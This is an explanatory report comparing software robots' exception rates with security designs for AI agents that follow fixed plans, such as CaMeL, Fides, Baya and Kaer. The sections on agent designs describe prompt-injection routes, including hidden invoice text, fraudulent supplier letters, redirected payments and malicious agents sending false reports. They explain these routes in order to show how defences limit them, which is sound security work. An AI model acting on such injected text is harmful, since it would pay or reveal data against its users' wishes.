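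Most of the ten causes that EY lists are organisational. A company may leave the project to its IT department, start without a business case, or not decide who will run the robots once they are working. Staff may drift to other tasks when a robot takes over their work, so the expected savings never appear. Some companies use slow methods meant for larger software projects or forget that robots need computers to run on. Others expect RPA to produce all the savings by itself, even when the work begins with a phone call or a paper form. Employees with a day or two of training can build a demonstration but may not know how to build a robot that handles errors in daily use.

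Only the other two causes, choosing a very complex process and trying to automate too much of it, are mainly about the work itself. A project could therefore fail even if every invoice were identical. It could also succeed with a robot that hands back a third of its invoices, if the other two-thirds save enough money, so the rate of exceptions can't be calculated from the failure rate of projects.

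EY suggests that a robot should at first do the lowest-value 70% of a process and leave the rest to people. A simple part of a process takes two to four weeks to automate, and automating the last 30% can add another two to four because it often involves complicated exceptions. If it takes that long, each percentage point of the last 30% takes more than twice as long to automate as one of the first 70%.

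EY's wording suggests that the 70% refers to the steps in each case, rather than to the share of cases that are routine. If a robot does 70% of the steps on every invoice, people still have to work on all of them, whereas a robot that finishes 70% of the invoices leaves people with only 30%. EY also gives an example of a project that takes 10 to 15 weeks instead of two to four, and exceptions cause only part of that delay. The last 30% adds two to four weeks, an unsuitable project method adds four, and unskilled developers add two or three.

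### Savings that shrank, and the 3% with 50 robots

McKinsey's *How to avoid the three common execution pitfalls that derail automation programs* describes a global bank with a multimillion-dollar case for robotic process automation (RPA). The bank first estimated that it could capture 80% of the value in the first year, then lowered the estimate to 50%, to 30%, and finally to less than 10% once development was under way. It then spent more than a year on a platform that combined RPA with AI, with much the same result.

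McKinsey doesn't break down the bank's losses, but it lists common reasons for such disappointments, including poor input data, too many variations between clients, and "off script" procedures that a quick demonstration doesn't reveal. These would all produce exceptions, so the case is some evidence that planners underestimate how irregular work is. But McKinsey sells advice on redesigning companies, and it chose the bank to show what happens to companies that automate without a redesign.

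It gives more detail about a professional-services firm that wanted to automate the work of 20 people and save 60% of their cost. The team turned out to serve hundreds of customers, each with its own requirements, and to use more than five input systems. The robot's design grew to hundreds of variations and still needed people at several points, so the firm abandoned the robot and commissioned an ordinary IT project to connect the systems.

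Much of this variety was probably foreseeable. If a customer's requirements are on file, a planner can look them up before opening the transaction. The firm struggled with the cost of writing and maintaining so many versions. Language models have greatly reduced that cost, but they would not necessarily have removed the points where people had to step in.

Another popular figure is that only 3% of companies have managed to use RPA on a large scale. It comes from Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?*, based on an online survey in September 2017. Of 424 respondents, 3%, or about 13, came from organisations with 50 or more robots. But 47% came from organisations with none, and many of these respondents had never heard of RPA or knew it only by name. Among organisations with any robots, about 6% had 50 or more. Deloitte's next survey put the overall figure at 4%.

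The number of robots is also a poor measure of success. In Deloitte's own example, about 150 robots at one bank do the work of at least 400 people, while a competitor needs about 500 robots for the same work. A smaller company might automate everything it wants to with ten robots. Deloitte helps companies build robots, and it presents the low figure as an opportunity most companies are missing.

Respondents named process standardisation as their biggest challenge, which is a more useful finding for planners. Deloitte adds that work that looks standard in a company's documents often differs between countries or business units. A robot needs instructions for each keystroke, so anyone who tries to write its script will find these differences.

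Satisfaction surveys measure exceptions even less directly. In Horses for Sources' *With 44% dissatisfaction, it's time to get real*, 56% of 355 operations leaders reported a positive experience of automation. The 44% in the title is everyone else, some of whom may have had no strong opinion. The analysts ran the survey with support from KPMG, another firm that advises companies on automation.

### What happens to each case

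Straight-through processing means completing a case without a person touching it. *Leveraging Machine Learning and Robotic Process Automation* (Stevens, Hartman and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to calculate the share of cases that one robot completes this way at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. Outside clinics send the hospital reports of colonoscopies, often by fax. A machine-learning model looks in each report for the date of the patient's next colonoscopy, and a robot enters that date in the patient's record. Nine rules, written in advance, define when the robot must leave the record alone.

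Between October 2023 and the end of 2024, the system processed 16,563 reports. The model found a date with enough confidence in 5,841 of them (35%). The robot updated the record for 4,512 of these and stopped at a business exception for the other 1,329 (22.8%). The last column of the table is a judgment based on the reasons given.

| Why the robot made no update | Reports | Share of those passed to the robot | Does a person need to act? |
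|---|---|---|---|
| Patient outside the standard screening age | 485 | 8.3% | Sometimes |
| Clinician had already set the date | 398 | 6.8% | Usually not |
| Patient had an individual screening schedule | 225 | 3.9% | Usually not |
| Record showed a more recent procedure | 189 | 3.2% | Usually not |
| Dates of the procedure and document did not match | 32 | 0.6% | Yes |

In most of these exceptions, therefore, the robot correctly did nothing. They would lower its straight-through rate but create little work.

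The robot updated records for 27% of the reports overall, a figure that also understates how well the system worked. Before launch, staff checked its results on 690 reports. It made 188 correct updates, correctly stopped at 74 business exceptions, and correctly entered nothing for 295 reports that contained no follow-up date. In total, 557 outcomes, or 81%, were correct. The errors were 130 missed dates and three wrong updates. The team accepted the missed dates because a more sensitive model extracted more wrong dates.

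The 81% figure also isn't the share of reports processed without human help, because the design sends any report without a high-confidence date to a queue for people to check, including reports that contain no date. A company deciding how many staff to keep would need to know how many reports reach that queue and how long each takes to check.

The source of the documents made a large difference. When the hospital ran a modified version of the system on 80,864 reports of its own colonoscopies, it updated 72% of the records. The outside reports came from many clinics and often lacked information. The two runs used different versions of the system and covered different periods, so the documents may not explain the whole gap. Still, a company that tested a robot only on its own paperwork could expect far too much from it.

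*Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (Průcha, 2023) reports success rates for 12 software robots, ten in banking and two in human resources. Each robot handled between 90 and 1,650 cases, and success rates ranged from 5% to 100%. Seven robots succeeded in more than 90% of their cases, and four succeeded in less than 70%.

Průcha chose ten of the twelve robots for their problems, so those rates are not typical. These ten had only recently gone into use, and robots can behave differently with real systems than they did in development. The other two were benchmarks that had run for more than two years and, according to Průcha, worked perfectly. They appear to be the two robots with names instead of numbers in the table, yet one has a success rate of 100% and the other 5%. Either the 5% is a mistake or "success" there does not mean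 that the robot worked properly. The robot with the 5% rate handled 1,000 of the 5,470 cases, and the overall success rate is about 74% with it and 89% without it.

Průcha gives bad input data and badly formatted forms as typical complications, and payments in an unusual currency as a less common one. A planner could foresee most of these, and developers can add a branch after a robot has failed on one. A planner that writes a new plan for each case would also need some way to learn from such failures, or it could leave the same gap in every plan. *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (2024) describes case studies of a hospital and a large business where robots took 12 to 18 months to set up, were only about 60% accurate at first, and needed several full-time employees to maintain them.

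People have failure rates too. *A framework to evaluate the viability of robotic process automation* (2020) gives a worked example of a step that employees carried out about 31 times a day, before anyone had built a robot. The step had 22 variants that complied with the company's rules and three uncommon ones that did not. It failed 5.33% of the time, or between one and two times a day.

Two US government audits that could have provided independent failure rates mainly examined savings. *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020), by the US tax agency's watchdog, TIGTA, reviewed a robot that helps the agency check whether contractors are eligible for work. TIGTA estimated that the robot had saved 2,740 hours by multiplying 1,096 contracts by the tax agency's own estimate of 2.5 hours per contract. TIGTA did not independently check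 the robot's accuracy, so the total would be the same if some of its answers had been wrong.

The General Services Administration, which manages property and purchasing for the US government, reported that more than 70 robots saved it over 240,000 hours a year. Its inspector general found in 2023 that the agency lacked evidence for its claimed savings, and recommended a process for checking that the robots performed as intended. The inspector general's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) concluded that the agency had since taken appropriate action.

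### When the screen changes

The hospital's counts contain no system exceptions. The 4,512 updates and 1,329 business exceptions account for every report the model passed to the robot. Staff may have repaired the robot and rerun it whenever a program failed, in which case a breakdown would appear as a delay rather than an unfinished case. Stevens and colleagues do warn that a software update could change the screen so that the robot no longer recognises it.

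Software testers have long had the same trouble, since they also use scripts to click through programs. *Adaptive Automation* (2015) describes four common causes of failure. A developer may change the internal name or type of a button, so the script can't find it. A change in appearance, such as rounded corners, new wording on a link or a shift of one pixel, may also break the script. An unexpected window may open. Or the page may load so slowly that the script acts before the page is ready.

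A person would hardly notice most of these changes, but *UFO2* (2025) points out that reordering buttons or relabelling menus can break a robot's script silently. If the script finds "Save" by its position and the software company moves "Delete" there, the robot may click "Delete" and continue without any error. When a script does stop, specialists may need considerable time to repair it, as *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation* (2025) notes. EY advises companies to tell their RPA teams about interface changes in time to update the robots.

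System exceptions also tend to come all at once. Suppose a robot processes 10,000 invoices a year, about 40 each working day. If a new screen stops it for two days, 80 invoices are late, which is only 0.8% of the year's total. If the same share were business exceptions, about one odd invoice would come up every three working days. A company needs someone who can repair the robot quickly when a system exception stops it, while a clerk can handle the business exceptions in a few minutes now and then.

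An agent that reads the screen should cope better with new layouts. In *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025) compared robots built in UiPath, an RPA program, with an agent using Anthropic's Computer Use. The robots were faster and more reliable at repetitive work on stable screens, while the agent adapted better when interfaces changed and took much less time to develop.

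Schulz and colleagues could not test that flexibility, because the laboratory's website kept the same layout throughout. Under those conditions the script did better, taking 16 seconds per patient and costing 3 cents per report, while the agent took 207 seconds and cost 19 cents. The agent also missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, and it made 11 wrong downloads to the script's five. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and now outdated model, so the difference in accuracy is a poor guide to current agents. Still, the script's speed and low cost show why a company might keep one for a screen that rarely changes.

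Companies can also combine a fixed sequence of steps with a model that makes decisions within some of them. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) reports that most of the business systems its authors observed worked this way. If a step in the plan is "save the invoice" and the model only has to find the right button, the plan can stay the same when the button's label changes. An unexpected window is harder to handle, because closing it may be harmless or may confirm something the planner never approved.

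### Which work gets a robot

A robot's exception rate describes work that somebody has already judged suitable for a script. Deloitte lists the usual requirements as digital data, clear rules, some standardisation and enough volume to repay the cost of development. EY recommends starting with processes of low or medium complexity. McKinsey estimated that basic RPA could handle only 12 to 18% of one organisation's general and administrative tasks.

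Companies often make work more regular before they automate it. In *A case study of lean digital transformation through robotic process automation*, a hospital standardised the fields in its reports, discarded outdated reports and removed unnecessary steps before building a robot. This is sensible, but it means the robot's later performance doesn't measure how predictable the original work was.

They can also leave the awkward part of the work to people. *Automating the Audit of Electronic Invoices with a Software Robot* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot at Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan that downloads electronic invoices from a government platform and compares them with the hospital's own records. Staff only have to check the mismatches, so the robot can do its job without finding out why an invoice is wrong.

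Published studies may add a further bias. *Robotic Process Automation* (2020), a review of the research literature, found that studies seldom mentioned negative effects or limitations. A company whose robot failed has little reason to let researchers write about it, although Průcha's account of problem robots is an exception.

Automation can save much less time on one task than on a similar one. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Robotic Process Automation for Cancer Registry Data Abstraction* examined robots that copy details from patients' records into a hospital's cancer registries. The robots cut the time per patient by 73.8% for stomach cancer but only 29.9% for breast cancer, whose records contained more scattered, free-form text. These figures measure time saved, not exception rates, but both tasks had seemed regular enough to automate.

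For all these reasons, robots' business exceptions probably understate how often office work in general would present a case that a plan doesn't cover. But they are also biased in the other direction, because a robot stops at many things that a person or a capable model would handle easily. It may reject an invoice because the date has slashes instead of hyphens, or because the supplier's name ends in "Ltd" instead of "Limited". Scripts also lack some branches that were foreseeable but too expensive to write.

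The two biases affect different exceptions, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Better models should greatly reduce stoppages caused by labels, layouts and formats. They help much less when information is missing or the next step depends on someone's answer. Such cases are probably more common in the work that companies never gave to robots. An agent could recognise the laboratory's website after a complete redesign and still not find the four patients who weren't registered there.

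## How plan-constrained agents work and what they do with exceptions

Like a software robot, a plan-constrained agent follows a script. But a language model, the planner, writes a new script for each request, and a second model can read documents or screens while the script runs. The main designs differ in when the planner chooses the steps and how much information it receives about what the agent finds.

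### A complete program, run by an interpreter

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, uses two language models, a planner and a quarantined model. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023. The planner reads the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted version of Python (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). The quarantined model reads untrusted content and returns data, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

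For the invoice, the program might look like this:

```
invoice = read_attachment(email)
details = ask_quarantined_model(invoice, "order number and amount")
order = find_order(details.order_number)
if order is missing:
    order = ask_purchasing_for_order(details)
repeat up to 3 times, while details.amount differs from order.amount:
    reply = ask_supplier_for_correction(order.supplier)
    details = ask_quarantined_model(reply, "order number and amount")
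if details.amount equals order.amount and manager_approves(order):
    pay(account_on_file(order.supplier), order.amount)
else:
    hand_to_clerk(invoice)
```

The planner never receives the invoice. Text hidden in the invoice may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can return only an order number and an amount.

The program handles a missing order and up to three corrections. The loop has a limit because CaMeL's version of Python doesn't allow open-ended loops. If the purchasing department replies that nobody ordered the goods, there is no order amount to compare, and the interpreter stops with an error. One more line would have handled this case, but the planner had to anticipate it.

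CaMeL also labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that uses these labels to allow or refuse the call. This helps when the steps are right but the data are wrong. *SPA* gives the example of an invoice with an attacker's account number. An agent could follow the steps the user wanted and still pay the attacker. A policy could refuse any payment to an account number that came from an email.

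### The same idea on a screen

If the accounting program has no functions for an agent to call, the agent has to click through its interface, and the planner has to plan those clicks without seeing the screen. CaMeL-NOVA, Foerster and colleagues' design, handles this by observing, verifying and acting.

To save the invoice, the program first has a quarantined vision model describe the screen. A model then compares the description with something the planner predicted, such as "a form with a Save button is visible". The result is OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN, and the interpreter takes the matching branch. If the form is there, the vision model finds the button's coordinates and the program clicks on them.

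A planner that anticipated the tax-code notice could add a check for it, followed by steps that look up the code in the company's records and type it in. Otherwise, the program might retry a few times and then stop. Foerster and colleagues reduce such failures by putting common routines in the planner's standing instructions, including routines for handling cookie banners and clicks that do nothing. A company could do the same for its accounting program's usual notices.

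The resulting plans averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for CaMeL's plans on tasks with named functions.

Working through a screen also weakens the guarantee. A plan can specify "click Save", but the vision model determines where to click, and a click there might delete something instead. Piet and colleagues point out that a fixed program therefore doesn't determine what a click will do. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply for the same reason, and Foerster and colleagues left them out.

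### A program over website functions

Compile-and-execute, the approach Piet and colleagues recommend, replaces clicks with functions such as "record invoice". Someone has to build these functions for each website before the agent can use the site. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built the functions by hand for four simulated websites, along with an agent called Baya that uses them.

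Each function has a written contract that lists its input and output types, the conditions that must hold before it runs, its effects on the website, and its possible errors. Some functions call the website's API, while others drive a browser through fixed steps. The planner can use both kinds in the same way.

To process an invoice, a planner of this kind would search a short catalogue, then read the full contracts of the functions it needs. Reading every contract would be impractical because one of the four websites has 1,028 operations in its programming interface alone. The planner then writes a Python program and tests it on simulated replies, such as an empty search result. A separate process runs the program on the real website, which the planner can't reach.

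A "record invoice" function may look up the tax code itself. If it returns an error instead, Baya's planner can revise the program, but that won't help if there is no function for entering a tax code.

The functions have to be trustworthy. If one secretly sent data elsewhere, every program that used it would too. Piet and colleagues warn that this could happen if a language model builds the functions by exploring web pages that contain hostile text, so they want someone to write the functions by hand or check them before use.

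### A planner that works step by step

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, whose planner chooses one action at a time, like a reactive agent, rather than following a complete plan. However, the software hides untrusted results from the planner. After the agent opens the invoice, the planner receives only a name such as "invoice_1" instead of the text. It can use that name to pass the invoice to another tool without reading it.

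When the planner needs information about the invoice, it can query a quarantined model that has a limited set of answers, for example on whether the amount matches the order. If the answer is no, the planner's next step can be to write to the supplier, even though nobody wrote a branch for that.

Fides hides only what would make the planner's information less trustworthy. If the company treats its accounting program's notices as trusted, the planner can read the notice about the tax code and respond to it. This is an advantage over a complete program, as long as the notice doesn't repeat text from the supplier.

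The planner can also open the invoice and read it in full. After that, the software treats the planner's decisions as untrusted, and a suitable policy will block payments and other consequential actions. The protection therefore depends on these policies as well as on hiding the text from the planner.

Fides fixes no plan in advance, so it is not strictly a plan-constrained agent. It belongs with the others because it keeps the supplier's free text away from the model that chooses consequential actions. However, it calls the planner at every step, which uses many tokens (the units of text a model processes). When Foerster and colleagues adapted Fides and CaMeL to work on screens, Fides added about 30 times as many tokens as the undefended agent used, while CaMeL added about twice as many.

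| Design | When the planner chooses the steps | What the planner learns during the run | If nobody foresaw the tax-code notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Before the run | Nothing | The function may handle it; otherwise the run stops |
| CaMeL-NOVA | Before the run | Nothing | A general fallback may help; otherwise the run fails |
| Compile-and-execute (Baya) | Before the run, with up to three revisions | Restricted error messages | The planner may be able to revise the program |
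| Fides | One at a time | Trusted results and short answers | The planner can read the notice if it counts as trusted |

Papers on these designs use "data-dependent" in different ways. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of tool calls would work for all possible data, as with an invoice that may or may not have an order. Foerster and colleagues use the term for tasks where untrusted data specifies the steps, as in the supplier's letter about its portal. A program with branches can handle the missing order, but it can't follow steps specified in the letter.

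### What the guarantee covers

All the designs that fix a complete program provide control-flow integrity, so nothing an outsider writes can add an action to the program. This also makes it possible to work out limits on the damage before the program runs. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) uses an example from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks, in which a bill tells the agent to make an additional payment. A reactive agent pays twice, but a plan with a single payment command that it never repeats can pay at most once, as can the invoice program above.

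Fides limits the supplier's influence differently. Each yes-or-no answer gives the planner one bit of information that a dishonest supplier may have affected. This can add up over a long case, since 20 answers can form about a million different sequences. The planner still decides what to do after each answer.

None of the designs guarantees that the data are true or that the plan is good. False data can still select the wrong branch, and if the planner leaves out the manager's approval, the interpreter will pay without it. Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues (2026) add in *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* that users may unknowingly ask for something unsafe, which isolating the planner doesn't prevent.

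### Plans and rules

A plan lists what may happen, unlike a set of rules, which lists what is forbidden. Process scientists make a similar distinction between procedural and declarative models. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (Burattin, Maggi and Sperduti, 2015) describes procedural models as "closed", meaning that they forbid whatever they don't mention. Declarative models are "open" and allow whatever their rules don't forbid. A declarative model with no rules allows everything, as *Inter-Paradigm Translation of Process Models using Simulation and Mining* (2016) notes.

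Declare, a language for writing declarative models, provides templates for rules. A "precedence" rule could allow payment only after approval. A "not response" rule could forbid payment after a manager has rejected an invoice. A "response" rule could require an eventual reply to every query from a supplier.

One argument for rules is that it is hard to list every acceptable way to do a piece of work. *Declarative Event-Based Workflow as Distributed Dynamic Condition Response Graphs* (2011) argues that procedural descriptions therefore tend to forbid too much. They can also be harder to change, because a new requirement may mean rewriting the whole procedure, while a declarative model needs only one more rule.

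The table compares the invoice program with a reactive agent that has three rules: pay only after approval, never pay a rejected invoice, and pay only into the account on file.

| What happens | The program | The agent with three rules |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's third correction is still wrong | Hands the invoice to a clerk | May ask for a fourth |
| Nobody ordered the goods | Stops with an error | May ask the supplier to explain |
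| An honest letter asks the company to register on a portal | Cannot register | May register |
| A fraudulent letter asks for the same thing | Cannot register | May register |
| Hidden text asks for a change to the account on file | Cannot change it | May change it, then pay into the new account |

The last row shows how easily a set of rules can miss something. The rule about the account on file looks sensible, but it protects nothing if the agent can edit the file. Someone could add a rule against editing, but only after noticing the problem.

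An agent held to a plan will usually leave work unfinished if the plan omits something, whereas an agent limited by rules can do harm if a rule is missing. A company will therefore generally prefer a plan when money is involved. It may prefer rules for sorting documents, where mistakes are easy to reverse and frequent stops would be a nuisance.

Rules that require an action are also hard to enforce during a run. Software can block a payment that lacks approval, but blocking actions can't produce a required reply that the agent hasn't sent. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the plan before it runs. Their program, CaMeLoT, maps the possible paths through a CaMeL plan and tests the rules on all of them. One of their example rules requires a security team's agent to resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes.

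If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends a description of that path to the planner, which tries to repair the plan. In the invoice example, this could catch a missing approval before the agent opens the email. The check can also reject safe plans, because it assumes loops can repeat any number of times.

Plans and rules can also work together during a run, as when CaMeL applies a policy to a tool call. Process scientists have combined them too. *Conformance Checking of Mixed-paradigm Process Models* (2020) covers models with procedural and declarative parts. *Bridging Imperative Process Models and Process Data Queries* (2025) translates a procedural model into relations between steps, which a user can relax to allow acceptable deviations. For invoices, a company might let an agent do the checks in any order but require approval before payment.

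### Writing the branch in advance

A designer can have the planner write a branch for an exception in advance, or let it write a new plan when the exception occurs. The agent can also hand the case to a person or stop.

| Response | Flexibility | Security | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch written in advance | Covers what the planner foresaw | Keeps control-flow integrity, but gives false data another branch to select | Little or none during the run |
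| Replanning | Can cover some surprises | Depends on what the planner reads | Little, if the new plan works |
| Escalation | Covers whatever a person can resolve | Depends on the person's judgment | Some for every exception |
| Stopping | None | Prevents further actions | Someone has to find and finish the work |

A program can gain branches and still be manageable. Piet and colleagues point out that the length of a program built from website functions depends on the logic of the task, not the number of possible results. When an agent works through the screen instead, a wrong step can take it to a different page, where it needs more branches. Foerster and colleagues warn that vague requests make these branches multiply exponentially.

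A very broad branch, such as one that lets the agent register on any portal a supplier names, can defeat the purpose of having a plan. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, argue that plans that try to accommodate every possible event generally permit too much.

Asking the user a few questions before the run can produce better branches. Piet and colleagues suggest this for ambiguous requests, such as one about "my projects", which could mean projects the user created or ones assigned to the user. A planner could also ask a clerk what to do if nobody ordered the goods. That takes some of the clerk's time, but the answer may apply to many invoices.

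### Replanning and the guarantee

If the planner reads the supplier's letter halfway through a case and writes a new plan, control-flow integrity no longer covers the remaining steps, because the supplier's text can influence them. The earlier steps were still safe, and any separate policies still apply. But if the planner reads new material and replans after every step, the agent becomes reactive.

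Replanning can be much safer if the planner learns only a little about what went wrong. Baya's planner receives its previous program and a restricted error message. In one example from Chow and colleagues, a website's documentation says that the quantity is optional when adding an item to a wish list, but the website rejects requests without one. The planner can see the mistake from the error message and add the quantity. The website's functions must never include text from users in these messages, or an outsider could use them to send text to the planner.

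Kaer restricts the messages further. It coordinates several agents and treats each one as potentially malicious. An agent that can't finish its part of a task has to choose a reason from a fixed list. The planner then sees a template for that reason, which suggests permitted repairs. The planner can change only the unfinished steps, and software checks the new plan against the user's and the system's policies. In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, Kaer blocked 92% of attacks. Most of the successful attacks exploited false results from agents rather than the replanning process.

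A malicious agent can still give a false reason. With ten reasons to choose from and three chances to replan, it could send 1,000 different sequences of reports. That gives it some influence over the planner, but it can't write its own instructions to the planner as it could in free text.

These restrictions also limit which exceptions an agent can handle. "Tax code required" fits easily into an error message or a fixed list, but the supplier's letter doesn't, because its useful part is the instructions, which the restrictions are meant to keep out. The planner could receive a signal that the supplier wants something unusual, but not instructions for handling it.

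*SPA* avoids the problem by calling the planner only once per request. It also doesn't tell the planner why a plan failed its security check, so the planner can't keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes. CaMeLoT provides this feedback. That seems reasonable for a single new request, because the feedback then comes from the request, the rules and the plan, which the supplier has had no chance to influence.

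### Handing the case over, or stopping

Unlike a restricted planner, a clerk can respond to the letter by calling the supplier on a number the company already has, confirming that the portal is real, and registering. The clerk can then tell the agent to continue, and the planner can safely use this instruction because it comes from a trusted person. But if the clerk pastes the supplier's letter into the instruction, the planner will treat the supplier's text as if the clerk had written it.

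The handover can also be partial. Piet and colleagues suggest letting the agent become reactive after the user agrees, but with fewer permissions. It might be allowed only to read pages, or need approval for each change. An agent could explore the portal and prepare the registration for a clerk to check. This takes less of the clerk's time than doing the whole job, but the clerk has to notice any mistakes before approving.

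The simplest response to an exception is to stop. *SPA* ends the request if any stage fails, including a tool call partway through the plan. This prevents further actions from doing harm, but earlier ones may already have had effects. An agent could ask a supplier for a correction and then stop, so that nobody is waiting for the reply. The invoice program puts the payment last, so most failures happen before any money is paid.

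The agent should also report clearly why it stopped. Baya's programs distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed. A clerk needs to know whether an order doesn't exist or the order system was down. Outsiders can also cause stops deliberately, for instance by sending many strange invoices. Chow and colleagues exclude such attacks from their guarantee.

### A store of tested workflows

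In most of these designs, a model writes a plan in seconds or minutes. Geambasu and colleagues think this is too little time for work that involves money or private data. They propose an AI Workflow Store, a shared collection of workflows that AI agents have designed, tested, attacked and gradually released, with help from human developers where needed. A user's agent would look for a suitable workflow and run it instead of inventing one.

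Their main example is the request "Book the Airbnb hotel that Bob recommended in his recent email." A quickly written program might search for emails from Bob, extract the listing and dates, and book. Geambasu and colleagues object that limits based only on the request can be too strict or too loose. If Bob put the details in a linked document, the program may not have permission to open it. The program may also accept an email from a different Bob.

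With more time, a team might choose a different design, such as an email program that recognises recommendations for trusted booking sites and shows a button beside them. The user would choose the right email by clicking, so the agent wouldn't have to guess which Bob was meant. A model might still extract the wrong dates, but developers could test for that and correct it as more people used the workflow.

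This is a fair criticism of hurried plans, but a tested workflow can have the same problem. Its developers also set its limits before they have seen Bob's email. Testing makes them more likely to have thought of linked documents, and one user's failure can lead to a fix for everyone. But the workflow still won't handle a new kind of exception when the first user encounters it.

The proposal also depends on many people making similar requests, so that they can share the cost of each workflow. Geambasu and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and don't test it. A workflow that cost $500 to develop would cost 50 cents per request if it served 1,000 requests, but $250 per request if it served only two.

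Business event logs offer only limited support for the hypothesis. They show a lot of repetition in some processes, but mostly within single organisations and in work regular enough to have its own system. Requests to a personal assistant may be more varied. A developer could get a first answer by sampling real requests, grouping those that one workflow could serve, and applying the Good-Turing estimate. If 30% of the requests were in groups of one, about 30% of future requests would need a workflow that no request in the sample needed.

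The result would depend on how general the workflows are. The requests "book the hotel Bob recommended" and "book the hotel Alice recommended over WhatsApp" could share one workflow. A workflow for acting on any recommendation would serve many more requests, but it would need broader permissions and be harder to test. Geambasu and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between generality and robustness.

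They also consider what should happen when no workflow fits. The agent could refuse, or make the user wait while the store develops a new one. It could combine several existing workflows, though the combination may be untested. Or it could handle the request reactively while the store prepares a workflow for next time. The last option is the most convenient but gives unusual requests the least protection, and a request that never comes up again wouldn't benefit from the new workflow.

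## How many agent tasks fit a plan made in advance

Two research teams have tried to estimate how many tasks a plan made in advance can cover, and their results differ widely. In one study, an agent with a fixed plan finished 15% of a set of desktop tasks on its first attempt. In the other, annotators reviewed a set of website tasks and judged that a program written in advance could complete all of them. The first figure is probably too low, because an agent can fail a task even when its plan covers it. The second depends on websites having functions that many of them lack.

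### Plans for desktop tasks

Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL-NOVA on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in desktop programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and an email program. CaMeL-NOVA plans a whole task before any model looks at the screen. Scripts check the results of 339 tasks. The other 30 have no usable automatic check, and the team counted them as successes by default.

For comparison, the team ran reactive agents with a limit of 15 steps. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, solved 60 of the 339 tasks in one attempt. When the same model only read the screen for CaMeL-NOVA's plans, the two together solved 51 tasks on the first attempt and 77 within three. The team also tested CaMeL-NOVA on just the tasks that reactive agents had already solved, 60 for UI-TARS and 109 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

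| Tasks | Reactive agent, one attempt | Fixed plan, first attempt | Fixed plan, within three | Fixed plan, within five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 339, with UI-TARS | 60 | 51 | 77 | Not reported |
| The 60 that UI-TARS had solved | 60 | 25 | 35 | 39 |
| The 109 that Claude had solved | 109 | 31 | 57 | 62 |

Foerster and colleagues report that fixed plans improve on small models by up to 19% and keep up to 57% of the performance of large ones. Both figures compare several attempts by the fixed plans with one by the reactive model. The 19% includes the 30 default successes on both sides, which gives the fixed plans 107 successes within three attempts and the reactive model 90 in one. With one attempt each and no default successes, the fixed plans solved 15% fewer tasks than the reactive model. The 57% is 62 tasks out of 109 within five attempts. At the first attempt, the figure was 28%.

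Counting the best of several attempts assumes that someone can tell which one worked and that failed attempts do no harm. OSWorld restores the computer to its starting state each time, but a company can't do that after an agent has paid the wrong supplier. The company could have the planner write five plans and choose one before running any, but it would need a reliable way to choose.

The 28% is biased in the other direction. Claude probably solved some of the 109 tasks by luck. The set also leaves out every task that Claude failed but a plan might have solved. The small model, UI-TARS, seems to have had many such tasks. If the first-attempt figures in the table come from the same runs, UI-TARS had failed on its own at 26 of the 51 tasks that the fixed plans solved.

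A likely reason is that the plans came from a much stronger model, apparently GPT-5, while the reactive UI-TARS had to do its own planning. Comparing 51 with 60 therefore mixes the harm from fixing the plan with the benefit of a better planner. Separating the two effects would require a test in which the same planner sees the screen at every step.

The team's version of Fides comes closest to that comparison. Its planner chooses one action at a time but learns only yes-or-no answers about the screen. It solved 20 of the 60 tasks at the first attempt and 40 within five attempts, while complete plans solved 25 and 39. Choosing each step after the previous answer therefore brought no clear gain. The answers may have been too short to help, since the planner still couldn't read an unexpected notice.

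### Why some plans failed

Some tasks that an agent fails could still have been planned in advance. One OSWorld task is to browse the natural products database on a medicines website, where no link on the opening page has that name. The correct steps are to open the list of drugs, look under categories and choose "Natural Products". A planner familiar with the site could have written those steps in advance. GPT-5 wrote its plan without knowledge of the layout, so the plan was to use the site's search box and then a general web search.

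Some of the failures may also be scoring errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In most of these, the scoring script had rejected a valid result, and in the rest the task was broken. Such errors affect reactive agents too, so they matter more for the absolute scores than for the comparison. In the genuine failures, agents more often planned badly or misjudged their results than clicked in the wrong place.

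Success also varied greatly by program. Within three attempts, the fixed plans solved 10 of 18 tasks in a code editor, but only 6 of 46 in a spreadsheet and 11 of 100 that involved several programs. The tasks involving several programs are the most like processing an invoice, which can involve email, a document and the accounting program. The reactive agents also did badly on these tasks, with UI-TARS solving three and Claude seven in one attempt each, so fixing the plan can't be the main reason for the low score.

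### How much depends on the planner

The choice of screen-reading model made little difference. Of the 60 tasks, UI-TARS completed 39 within five attempts, a larger open model completed 40, and Claude completed 41.

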